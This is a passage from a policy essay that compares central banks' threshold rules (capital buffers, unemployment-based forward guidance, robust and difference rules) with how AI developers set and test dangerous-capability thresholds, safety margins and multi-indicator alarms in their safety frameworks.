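Anthropic's first policy measured its safety margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Testers were supposed to design evaluations that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. Because the policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, a model should not have been able to cross the whole margin between rounds of testing.

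In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict the effect of a sixfold increase. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

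The equation from item response theory shows why such a margin is hard to verify. Suppose a model passes 5 per cent of a set of hard tasks. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds half a unit of ability, the larger model will pass 16 per cent of the tasks, and if each adds a whole unit, it will pass 41 per cent. Nobody knows which until somebody has trained the larger model, so even a developer who measures the margin of compute precisely cannot say beforehand how much capability it covers.

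At the same time, Anthropic extended its testing interval from the three months required by its first policy to six months, so that its testers would not have to rush. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days late because the testers were improving their elicitation.

Under the trigger formula, a longer interval between tests could be a stronger precaution if it allows more careful testing. Suppose rushed tests every three months have a standard error of 10, careful tests every six months have a standard error of 5, and better tools add 2 points to a model's ability every three months. The margin has to cover both the measurement error and the gains before the next test. With a 5 per cent trigger, the company would need a margin of 18.4 points with the rushed tests and 12.2 with the careful ones. The rushed tests would be the better choice only if the gains exceeded about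 8 points every three months. Anthropic could not make this comparison with real numbers. According to version 2.2 of the policy, it measured the accumulated improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect.

That version, in force from 14 May 2025 until the rewrite of February 2026, required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if people improved it with widely available methods. The evidence had to cover the most likely attackers and their methods, include tests on versions without safety training, and forecast how results might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

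Eight days later Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and model theft, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the formula's terms, Anthropic acted on a probability well short of certainty, but the policy did not specify what probability was enough. The trigger in the example is 91.8 if "unlikely" means below 5 per cent and 95.8 if it means below 20 per cent. The activation may also have been a false alarm, because the leading models gave people a modest advantage at most in the trial with 153 novices that began that summer. A false alarm would not make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic did not have the trial result in May 2025 and a low trigger is supposed to produce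 some false alarms.

Anthropic took a similar precaution with automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for that capability, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A report is far less of a burden than a delayed release, so it makes sense to require one at a much lower probability that the threshold has been crossed.

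The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to apply safety margins that allow for uncertainty and for the possible failure of safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. In its 2025 comparison of company frameworks, the Institute found that most thresholds were qualitative. xAI was an exception. It aimed to have its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, but had not linked that limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Without such a link, nobody can tell whether the limit includes a safety margin.

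### Unknown losses, false alarms and wide error bands

Nobody can reliably estimate L for a catastrophe that has never happened. But a company cannot avoid the question by omitting L, because any decision about when to act implies a judgement of how bad a missed crossing is relative to a false alarm. A panel that waits until it is 50 per cent sure of a crossing treats missing one as no worse than a false alarm. If it waits until it is 90 per cent sure, it treats a false alarm as nine times worse than a missed crossing, which would be hard to defend in public.

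The trigger is also less sensitive to L than to the standard error. In the table, starting from an L of 99 and a standard error of 5, raising L to 999 lowers the trigger by about 4 points, while doubling the standard error lowers it by almost 12. A company in that position would gain more from measuring capability better than from arguing about the size of the catastrophe.

That reassurance depends on assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are very rare. With a distribution that makes large errors more common (Student's t with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 5), the same increase in L lowers the trigger by 28 points. The history of the output gap gives some reason to worry about this, since the models' own error bars were sometimes far too narrow. A company should therefore check its error bars against past revisions where it can, and treat triggers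 based on very small probabilities as approximate.

False alarms are a more practical difficulty. If a company acts at a probability of 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 alarms that only just reach the trigger will be false. Users lose legitimate help, staff grow sceptical, and governments may stop listening. These harms belong in C, and they may grow with every alarm. If they raised C from 1 to 3 while L stayed at 19, the company should wait until the probability reached 13.6 per cent, and the trigger would rise from 91.8 to 94.5.

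A higher C weakens the case for early action but does not remove it. A company can reduce C by starting with narrow measures that most users never notice. It can also say that its measures are precautions, so that a later finding of no danger does not seem to contradict what the company said. Persuading other companies and governments to act is harder, as Anthropic found in the case of biological weapons, perhaps because a false alarm would harm them directly.

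If error bands keep widening, a low trigger may end up applying to every model. Pure worst-case reasoning has this problem from the start, because it means applying safeguards whenever a crossing is possible and would do more harm than a false alarm, whatever the evidence. The probability rule is less extreme, because a test too noisy to reveal anything leaves p unchanged. If experts had good reason to put the chance of danger at 1 per cent before such a test, it would stay there, below a 5 per cent trigger.

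But developers no longer have good reason to start from 1 per cent when models are improving quickly and passing the old tests. Acting is then the right response to the costs assumed here, even if it means acting on every new model. The developer can escape by building a better test, since halving the standard error from 10 to 5 raises the trigger by 8 points. (It could also escape by reporting a smaller error than it has, so somebody else should check the figure.)

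Wide error bands do more damage where a framework has several levels. Suppose ordinary safeguards are enough up to 100, stronger ones are needed from 100, and much more burdensome ones from 120. If each set applies once there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has reached the relevant level, and the standard error is 15, the safeguards for 120 apply from an estimate of 95.3. A model with an estimate of 96 is probably below the first danger level, yet the company would have to apply the safeguards for the second. If applying the second set unnecessarily does more harm, it should require a higher probability. At 20 per cent, it would apply from an estimate of 107.4, which is above the first danger level. A framework that requires the same probability for a filter as for a halt will therefore apply either the filter too late or the halt too early.

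## Thresholds that central banks have used themselves

Central banks can move interest rates in quarter-point steps, so they can respond to a small change in their estimates with a small change in policy. Most AI capability thresholds call for a yes-or-no decision. Two policies of central banks and bank regulators are closer to this: a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold against rare crises, and a promise to leave interest rates unchanged until unemployment fell to a stated level.

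### Capital against rare crises

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have at stake. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, added a countercyclical capital buffer to its Basel III rules. National authorities raise the buffer when lending has grown excessively and release it when losses arrive, so that banks can keep lending.

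Nobody can observe whether lending is excessive, so the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) uses the credit-to-GDP gap as an indicator. To calculate the gap, a national authority adds up all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, divides it by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. It subtracts the trend because credit tends to grow faster than GDP as a financial system develops, without any crisis following.

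The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data. Economists usually set the filter's smoothing parameter at 1,600 for quarterly output. The Committee set it at 400,000, which makes the curve bend much more slowly and suits a credit cycle about four times as long as the business cycle. The filter is one-sided, so the trend for each quarter depends only on data up to that quarter.

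When the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide gives a buffer of zero. From 10 points upwards it gives 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Between the two points the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

In the first quarter of 2006, British households and companies owed £1,708 billion and GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3 per cent. The trend was 128.1 per cent, so the gap was 6.2 points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.3 per cent. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed an extra £1.3 billion of capital. One quarter later the gap was 9.7 points and the buffer would have been 2.4 per cent. Because the buffer rises gradually with the gap, an error of one point in the gap changes the buffer by at most 0.3 points, whereas a small error near a yes-or-no threshold can change the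 decision.

The Committee chose 2 and 10 by looking at the gap before 24 past banking crises. The lower point had to give at least two to three years' warning, since banks get up to a year to raise the capital, but it also had to be high enough that banks would need no buffer in normal times. The upper point had to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. In Britain the gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis began there. The guide would have failed in Germany, where the gap averaged −11 in the year before the 2007 crisis. The Committee attributes that crisis to banks' international exposures, which a measure of domestic borrowing does not capture.

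The gap is also a poor guide to when to release the buffer. Britain's gap reached 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking, so a regulator who followed the formula would have required the full buffer just as banks needed to use it. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to treat the formula as a starting point and to explain their decisions publicly. The ECB (2019) calls this approach "guided discretion".

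### False alarms, or early ones

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, tested the US credit gap for 1980 to 2010 as Orphanides and van Norden had tested the output gap. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and again arose mostly because later data changed the estimated trend.

With the Committee's filter, the typical revision was 5.4 points. Between the guide's lower and upper thresholds, an error of that size changes the buffer by 1.7 points, or two-thirds of its full range.

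Edge and Meisenzahl also counted false alarms, assuming that regulators would act whenever the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its values so far. Later estimates confirmed only 40 per cent of these alarms, but the alarms caught 91 per cent of the quarters that later estimates put in the top tenth. By the rule p ≥ C/(C + L), an alarm that is right 40 per cent of the time is worth acting on if a missed crossing does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

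The false alarms could have been expensive. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that raising requirements by 2 points at the end of 2001 would have cut US bank lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. At the upper figure, inflation-adjusted lending would have shrunk in the year after the 2001 recession instead of staying flat.

Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, defended the credit-to-GDP gap in 2014. They argued that because regulators need a warning of crises, a real-time gap should be judged by whether crises follow it, not by comparison with a later estimate of the trend. Their earlier paper with Claudio Borio, *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (2011), supports the gap on that test. The three economists compared the gap with other variables and found that it performed best as a guide to building up the buffer.

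Whether the US signal in the second quarter of 2003 was a false alarm depends on whether it is judged against the later estimate of the trend or against the crisis that began in 2007. Edge and Meisenzahl use the later trend and call it a false alarm. But on the Basel Committee's figures, the US credit-to-GDP gap averaged 9.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2003 and never fell below 6.9 before the crisis. Regulators who followed the guide would have required a buffer of at least 1.5 per cent throughout those four years.

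The defence is persuasive about what the gap is for, but the gap's record across 24 crises is weaker evidence than that number suggests. The Committee picked its two points after seeing those crises, and nine of them belong to the single episode of 2007–08. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that Drehmann and James Yetman tested several fixes and found problems with them too.

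AI developers cannot use this defence yet. A quick biology test might measure capability poorly and still be a good alarm, but showing that would require a set of past catastrophes and the test results that preceded them. Without such a record, developers can only check their alarms against later and better estimates of capability.

### A buffer for ordinary times

Many regulators now aim to have banks hold a capital buffer before warning signs appear. This "positive neutral" buffer applies even when risk seems neither high nor low. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reported that at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted one or were doing so, with target rates from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition for a buffer.

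One reason regulators gave was that they might recognise a build-up of risk too late or underestimate it. Another was that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and again when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and it could not have built up capital ahead of either. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5 per cent to zero in March 2020.

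A standing buffer costs something every year, but regulators can limit the cost by introducing the buffer gradually while banks are profitable. Some regulators also reduced other requirements in exchange. The Bank of England did this when it raised its neutral rate from 1 to 2 per cent, so that banks' overall capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same.

The number of adopters shows that regulators distrust their ability to detect risk in time, but it does not show that the neutral buffer works. Most of the 17 built theirs up after the pandemic and have had little occasion to release it. The neutral buffer is also too small for the worst cases. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Regulators still have to detect a large build-up of risk, but detecting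 it late does less damage when banks already hold some of the capital they need.

The corresponding policy for AI would be a standing level of safeguards on every frontier model, whatever the tests show. Suppose a new generation of models has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the danger level, testers would then have a 30 per cent chance of noticing too late, and standing safeguards would prevent half the resulting harm. On average, the safeguards would prevent 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent, of the harm from noticing too late, and they are worth having if they cost less than that. If testers were twice as likely to notice too late, the safeguards would be worth twice as much. Anthropic's commitment to maintain its existing safeguards already partly works this way.

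The analogy is limited because capital absorbs losses from any cause, whether a property crash or a pandemic, while some AI safeguards address only one danger. A filter for biology questions, for example, does nothing about cyberattacks. A standing level of AI safeguards should therefore favour measures that help against many dangers, such as protecting a model from theft, monitoring its use and being able to restrict access quickly. Another difference is that regulators release the capital buffer in an emergency, when an AI developer would want its safeguards at their strongest.

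### Two promises about unemployment

By 2012 the Federal Reserve had held its interest rate near zero for four years and could hardly cut it further. It could still encourage borrowing by persuading people that the rate would stay low, and it had said it expected to keep the rate there until at least mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with economic conditions. The rate would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, the committee projected inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2013). Jeffrey Lacker cast the only vote against the decision, objecting to both the bond purchases and the way the committee had described the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2012).

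The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8 per cent. Its rate-setting committee said in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) that it intended to keep its interest rate at 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent.

The committee had considered using the output gap as the condition but rejected it because the gap is unobservable, hard to explain and very uncertain. GDP growth was easier to explain, but statisticians revise it so much that it could have crossed a threshold in the first published figures and been back below it in figures published a few months later. Since 1993, the first figures had shown annual growth rising above 3 per cent on four occasions, and revisions removed two of these within six months. The data available in 2013 showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in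 the first figures.

Unemployment figures come out monthly, change little after publication and have a sampling error of only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Carney, the Bank's governor, called them reliable and well understood. But unemployment was only an indicator of slack in the economy, so the committee also needed an estimate of u*, which Bank staff put at about 6.5 per cent with considerable uncertainty. The committee set the threshold half a point above that estimate because it expected to start raising rates before unemployment fell to that level. Choosing a well-measured indicator avoided most data revisions but did not remove the uncertainty about the danger level.

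The Bank of England attached three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise. The first was a forecast by its monetary policy committee that inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 per cent in 18 to 24 months. That forecast depended on the committee's estimate of slack, so if the estimate was wrong, the first knockout might fail to trigger. The committee therefore added a second, based on other people's expectations of inflation. The third was a warning from the Bank's financial stability committee. An AI developer could likewise add a backstop that does not rely on its own capability tests, such as a finding by an outside evaluator.

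### Why neither threshold was automatic

The Bank of England distinguished a threshold from a trigger. A trigger would require its committee to raise the interest rate immediately, whatever else was happening, while a threshold would only require it to reconsider the rate. The Bank chose a threshold because no single indicator summarises the economy and nobody can foresee every situation in which unemployment might reach 7 per cent. The committee accepted that this flexibility would make its promise about interest rates less informative, and so perhaps less effective. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, also said that unemployment reaching 6.5 per cent would not automatically lead to a rate rise.

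Both banks soon needed the flexibility.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Latest unemployment figure | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Forecast crossing | During 2015 | Even chance by the third quarter of 2016 |
| Actual crossing | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| Replacement | March 2014: a broad assessment of jobs, inflation and financial conditions | February 2014: a broad assessment of spare capacity, with a promise of gradual rises |
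| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The Bank of England had thought there was an even chance that a certain fall in British unemployment would take three years. Unemployment fell by more than that in nine months. The Bank's *Inflation Report* (2013) had explained that this could happen if output recovered but productivity did not, because companies would then have to hire more people. That is largely what followed. In the United States, part of the fall in unemployment came from people leaving the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate without anyone finding a job.

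The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both changed their guidance before unemployment reached their thresholds. Economics Online's *Forward guidance* dates the British update to February 2014, and the Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold a month later, when unemployment was 6.7 per cent. The Bank of England's new guidance relied on an estimate that spare capacity was 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. This measure is very similar to the output gap, which the Bank had rejected six months earlier as too uncertain.

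Raising rates automatically when unemployment reached 7 per cent would probably have done harm, by restraining an economy that still had plenty of room to grow. British inflation fell to about zero in 2015, and by 2018 the Bank had lowered its estimate of u* to about 4.25 per cent. But people had treated the threshold as a date for a rate rise. City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, published in August 2013, is an example. When unemployment crossed the threshold early, the Bank had to explain why rates would not rise early too.

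### What a crossing should require

These cases support saying in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but they only weakly support leaving the response open. The central banks had promised not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. Once it did, they had kept their promise and could do as they thought best. An AI developer promises to act after a crossing, so if it is then free to do nothing, it has promised very little. The likely errors also differ, since raising rates automatically in 2014 would have been a response to a false alarm, whereas capability thresholds exist mainly to prevent missed crossings.

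A developer can keep some flexibility by separating the test result from the finding about the model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds resemble the Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold, because a panel reviews the evidence when a score reaches one. A framework could add a deadline for that review and temporary protections until it ends. If the panel finds that the model has the dangerous capability, the framework should require specific safeguards, which would make the finding a trigger in the Bank's sense.

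The framework should also say what the finding does not require. OpenAI may have been sensible to pause only some of its work over Astra, but outsiders could have judged that decision more easily if the framework had said beforehand which work would stop and which could continue.

The early crossings suggest also preparing for AI models to reach thresholds sooner than forecast. But they are weak evidence of a general bias in forecasts, because there are only two and both concern unemployment in the same recovery.

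The case for preparing early depends more on the costs. Suppose a developer expects a model to cross a threshold in 18 months, with a standard error of six months, and needs six months to build the safeguards. If it aims to finish on the forecast date, it has a 50 per cent chance of being late. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, it must start in about two months and finish in about eight. If the model crosses the threshold later than that, the developer has spent the money sooner than necessary, but it also has tested safeguards, some of which it could add to the standing level straight away.

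## Rules that depend less on the estimate

A safety margin allows for errors in an estimate, but someone still has to produce the estimate and judge how wrong it might be. Economists have also looked for policy rules that work tolerably well when the estimate is bad, and for rules that don't use the estimate at all.

### Tolerable in every model

In some models of the economy, firms set prices based on what they expect the central bank to do, so a believable commitment to higher interest rates lowers inflation quickly. In others, inflation depends on past inflation, and the bank can only slow the economy and wait. The best rule for one kind of model may work badly in the other. A robust rule gives acceptable results in every model that policymakers take seriously, even if it isn't the best rule for any of them. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference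 Models*, compare choosing such a rule to finding one that a whole committee can accept when each member believes a different model.

To test a rule, researchers let it set the interest rate in a model of the economy and calculate how much inflation and output would vary under realistic shocks. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999) did this with four models of the US economy. Levin and colleagues favoured first-difference rules, which set the quarterly change in the interest rate instead of its level. They found that a first-difference rule tuned to one model came very close to the best available results in the other three. Rules with more variables or more past data typically did poorly outside the model they were tuned to, because the extra terms fitted the peculiarities of that model.

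A later study, *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003), shows how badly a rule tuned to one model can perform in another. It used five models and tested rules that could respond to forecasts. It measured each rule's loss, a weighted sum of the variation in inflation and output. The benchmark for each model was the best simple rule that used current data and moved interest rates no more than the rule being tested. A rule tuned to a model in which output and inflation change slowly had a loss 831 per cent above the benchmark in a small forward-looking model. The rule tuned to the forward-looking model had a loss 174 per cent above the benchmark in the slow-moving one.

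The three economists then searched for the rule with the lowest average loss across all five models. With the same weights on inflation and output, that rule's loss was never more than 19 per cent above the benchmark. For rough comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the US economy's loss was about 125 per cent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

This robust rule responds to forecast inflation a year ahead and the current output gap, and changes the interest rate gradually. But Levin and colleagues assumed that the central bank knows the output gap in real time, so their rule is robust to disagreement about how the economy works but not to bad estimates of the gap. Leaving the gap out of the rule more than doubled the loss in three of the five models, even when they tuned the rule separately to each model.

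All five models assume that people look ahead. Levin and Williams included a model in which people do not, and first-difference rules generally made it unstable. The bank kept raising rates while it waited for earlier increases to work, then had to cut them, and the swings grew. Even a rule designed for the worst case can fail this way if the designer considers only small departures from one model.

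A rule that followed the previous interest rate less closely did well in all three of their models. When the bank gave output half the weight of inflation, the average loss was at most 15 per cent above the best possible. They found no simple rule that worked well in all three models when the bank gave output no weight.

Levin and Williams explain these results by a model's "fault tolerance", an engineering term that here means how slowly the results worsen as a rule's settings move away from their best values. In their example with weight on both goals, settings that suit the backward-looking model also work acceptably in the forward-looking one, but the reverse is not true, so the compromise has to lean towards the backward-looking model. A safety panel whose members disagree about what a test score means could reason in the same way. They can ask how much harm each proposed trigger would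 do if each member were right, and lean towards the view under which a badly placed trigger does the most harm.

### Steering by changes

Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, removed both natural rates from the rule. For their main model of the US economy, the best rule of this kind is:

change in interest rate = 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

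The bank applies it every quarter. It raises the rate when inflation is above target or unemployment is falling.

By comparison, Taylor's rule raises the interest rate by half a point for each point of the output gap. By the rule of thumb that one point of unemployment corresponds to two points of output, this means one point for each point that unemployment is below u*. Suppose inflation is 3 per cent, the inflation target and r* are both 2 per cent, and unemployment has just fallen from 5.1 to 5 per cent. An economist who puts u* at 4 per cent gets an interest rate of 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1, or 4.5 per cent. One who puts it at 6 per cent gets 6.5 per cent, so their two-point disagreement about u* changes the rate by two percentage points.

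The two economists agree under the difference rule. The first thinks unemployment was 1.1 points above u* last quarter and is 1 point above it now. The second thinks it was 0.9 points below u* and is now 1 point below. Both think unemployment fell by 0.1 points, so both raise last quarter's rate by 0.35 + 0.6, or about 0.95 points. A constant error in u* cancels when they subtract one quarter's gap from the next, and the rule doesn't need r* because it starts from the previous interest rate.

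This works because errors in u* last for years. Subtracting one reading from the next therefore removes most of the error, while averaging several readings removes little of it.

### The cost of overconfidence

Orphanides and Williams compared rules under different sizes of error in the estimates of the natural rates. Their baseline is the error a central bank would make if it had the right statistical model but only the data available at the time. A bank with the wrong model could make errors about twice as large. The "flexible" rules in the table combine Taylor's terms with the previous interest rate and the change in unemployment. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

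| Rule | No error | Baseline error | Twice baseline | Three times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Flexible rule tuned for no error | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Flexible rule tuned for baseline error | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

A bank that prepares for the baseline error but turns out to know the natural rates perfectly has a loss 14 per cent higher than necessary, while one that assumes perfect knowledge and makes the baseline error has a loss more than three times as high as necessary. Underestimating its errors therefore raises a bank's loss far more than overestimating them. A bank that thinks its errors could be anywhere from zero to twice the baseline should plan for errors larger than the midpoint, because Orphanides and Williams found that the best rule for such a bank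 was closer to the one for twice the baseline.

The overconfident rules fail because they respond strongly to a gap that may not exist. Janet Yellen, a Federal Reserve governor in the mid-1990s, calculated the effect in her published comments on the paper. Under a rule with only Taylor's two terms, tuned as if u* were estimated without error, a lasting one-point underestimate of u* would leave inflation about 12 points above target.

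Orphanides and Williams imitated the 1970s by simulating a rise of 1.5 percentage points in both natural rates, which the central bank recognised only gradually. Under the flexible rule tuned as if the bank's estimates had no error, inflation rose by nearly 7 points and was still almost 3 points above target after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first but returned to target much sooner.

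### What a difference rule still needs

Adding up the quarterly changes shows what replaces the missing estimates:

rate now = starting rate + 0.35 × (sum of all quarterly inflation misses) − 5.96 × (total change in unemployment)

If the starting rate was 2 points too low and unemployment has not changed, inflation would have to run a point above target for almost six quarters before the rule raised the rate by those 2 points. The bank can do without an estimate of r* or u* only because it can eventually see from inflation that its interest rate is wrong.

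That correction comes late, which matters most in an economy that responds slowly. In Orphanides and Williams's backward-looking model, when the bank made the baseline error, the loss was 5.13 under the difference rule and 2.53 under the flexible rule tuned for no error. The difference rule did better only when errors were three times the baseline.

Yellen had seen the danger when she joined the rate-setting committee in 1994. The committee was raising rates and checking at each meeting for signs that the economy was slowing, and she feared that it would go too far because the effects of earlier increases had yet to appear. Taylor's rule was a useful check because it suggested a rate of about 6 per cent, and the increases did stop there. She calculated that the difference rule would have raised the rate to double digits by 1996, although she conceded that this calculation was a bit unfair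 because the economy would have responded along the way. Jonathan Parker, the other discussant, doubted that three small and fairly similar models were a hard enough test.

### Growth in a capability index

A developer can apply the same subtraction to capability scores. If testers underestimate every model's ability by 5 points because they fail to draw it out fully, the difference between two models' scores is still correct. Estimates of AI progress also seem steadier than estimates of particular models. ErnestScribbler found this for METR's doubling time, and Anterola and colleagues cite a similar finding that the Epoch index's slope over time depends little on which benchmarks it includes.

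The error cancels only if it stays the same from one model to the next. Newer models can often make better use of tools and extra computing time, so testers who keep their old setup may underestimate a new model by more than they underestimated its predecessor. METR's January 2026 revision, which made the trend steeper, showed that errors had differed between older and newer models.

Scores on a nearly saturated test barely rise as ability improves, so progress looks slower than it is. An index made from many benchmarks avoids this as long as enough of them are still hard.

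Subtracting one score from another also adds noise. If two scores have independent standard errors of 2 points each, their difference has a standard error of 2.8. Dividing by a short interval magnifies the error further, so a rate measured between two models released a month apart is nearly useless.

### A three-step test for acceleration

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for automated AI research. It would apply when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. They took the factor of five from OpenAI's Critical threshold and read its "several months" as three. Three months at that pace bring 15 months' progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double the trend rate, as in Anthropic's threshold, also brings 12 extra months' progress.

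The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Fit a trend to a company's past scores over a fixed period, such as 2024, to get a baseline in points per year.
3. Compare the company's latest frontier model with an earlier one released at least three months before, and divide the rate of improvement by the baseline. A result of 5 or more crosses the threshold.

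The baseline period has to stay fixed. If progress sped up by 50 per cent every year and each year's rate became the next year's baseline, the ratio would always be 1.5, and the test would not detect that progress had become five times as fast after four years.

Anterola and colleagues applied the procedure to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a graph in Anthropic's April 2026 system card. (Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different set of benchmarks.) Mythos scored 161. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had come out only two months before, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos.

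| Comparison | Gain | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Mythos did not cross the threshold on either comparison. At five times the baseline, it would have scored 30 points more than Opus 4.5 instead of 16. If Mythos's score were 5 points too low and the other scores were right, the ratio would rise only to 3.5. The baseline is the least reliable number because it comes from two models instead of the fitted trend that the procedure calls for. If those two models' scores each have a standard error of 2 points, moving the baseline up or down by its own standard error gives a ratio between about 2.3 and 3.2. Mythos stays below the threshold in each of these cases, but this result applies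 only to April, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

A high ratio would not show that AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking what went into the research, but also argue that much faster progress justifies extra safety measures whatever its cause.

### Reaching the danger level on trend

For most dangerous capabilities, a rule based on growth has a more basic flaw, which is that a model can reach the danger level without triggering the rule. Suppose a model scores 145, the danger level for helping with biological weapons is 170, and scores rise at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year. A model reaches the danger level after about 18 months, and the ratio is 1 throughout. At four times the baseline rate, it takes less than five months, and the test still registers nothing.

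The objection rules out using growth alone to decide when to add safeguards against misuse. It has less force for automated research, where much of the fear is about acceleration itself. The central bank's difference rule avoids the objection because it includes inflation, which eventually reveals an error in the level. An AI developer would often discover such an error only when a catastrophe occurred.

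The growth rate can still determine how often to test the level. A developer with a margin of 8 points needs new tests about every six months at the baseline rate, but about every two months at the rate from Opus 4.5 to Mythos. A constant elicitation shortfall would not affect that interval, though it would use up part of the margin.

### Acting on any of several alarms

A developer can also rely less on any one estimate by using several indicators and acting when any of them reaches its trigger. The Bank of England's three knockouts worked this way. But each added indicator can cause more false alarms.

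Suppose that each indicator raises an alarm for 60 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed crossing a loss of 19.

| Rule | False alarms among safe models | Dangerous models missed | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
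| One indicator | 5% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Any of two | 10% | 16% | 0.39 |
| Any of three | 14% | 6% | 0.25 |
| Any of four | 19% | 3% | 0.216 |
| Any of five | 23% | 1% | 0.223 |
| At least two of five | 2% | 9% | 0.186 |

Going from one indicator to four cuts the expected cost by almost three-quarters, even though false alarms nearly quadruple. A company that released six safe models a year would have about one false alarm a year, instead of about one every three years. Adding a fifth indicator makes the rule slightly worse. If only one of the five raises an alarm, the other four are evidence that the model is safe, and the probability of danger is 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent at which the company should start to act, given these costs. Requiring two alarms out of five is better because it takes account of the indicators that stayed below their triggers.

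The independence of the indicators matters more than their number. Suppose that for one dangerous model in five, poor elicitation hides the dangerous capability from every test at once, and that each indicator still catches 60 per cent of dangerous models overall. A rule that acts when any of four indicators raises an alarm would then miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, instead of the 3 per cent it would miss if the indicators failed independently, with no reduction in false alarms. Four benchmarks run by the same team with the same tools could easily share such a failure. A developer would do better to combine its own benchmarks with attacks by an outside evaluator and trials with real users, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. It could respond to one alarm with a review and temporary protections, and reserve the most burdensome safeguards for cases where a second indicator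 also raises an alarm.

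## Acting on forecasts or waiting for observed effects

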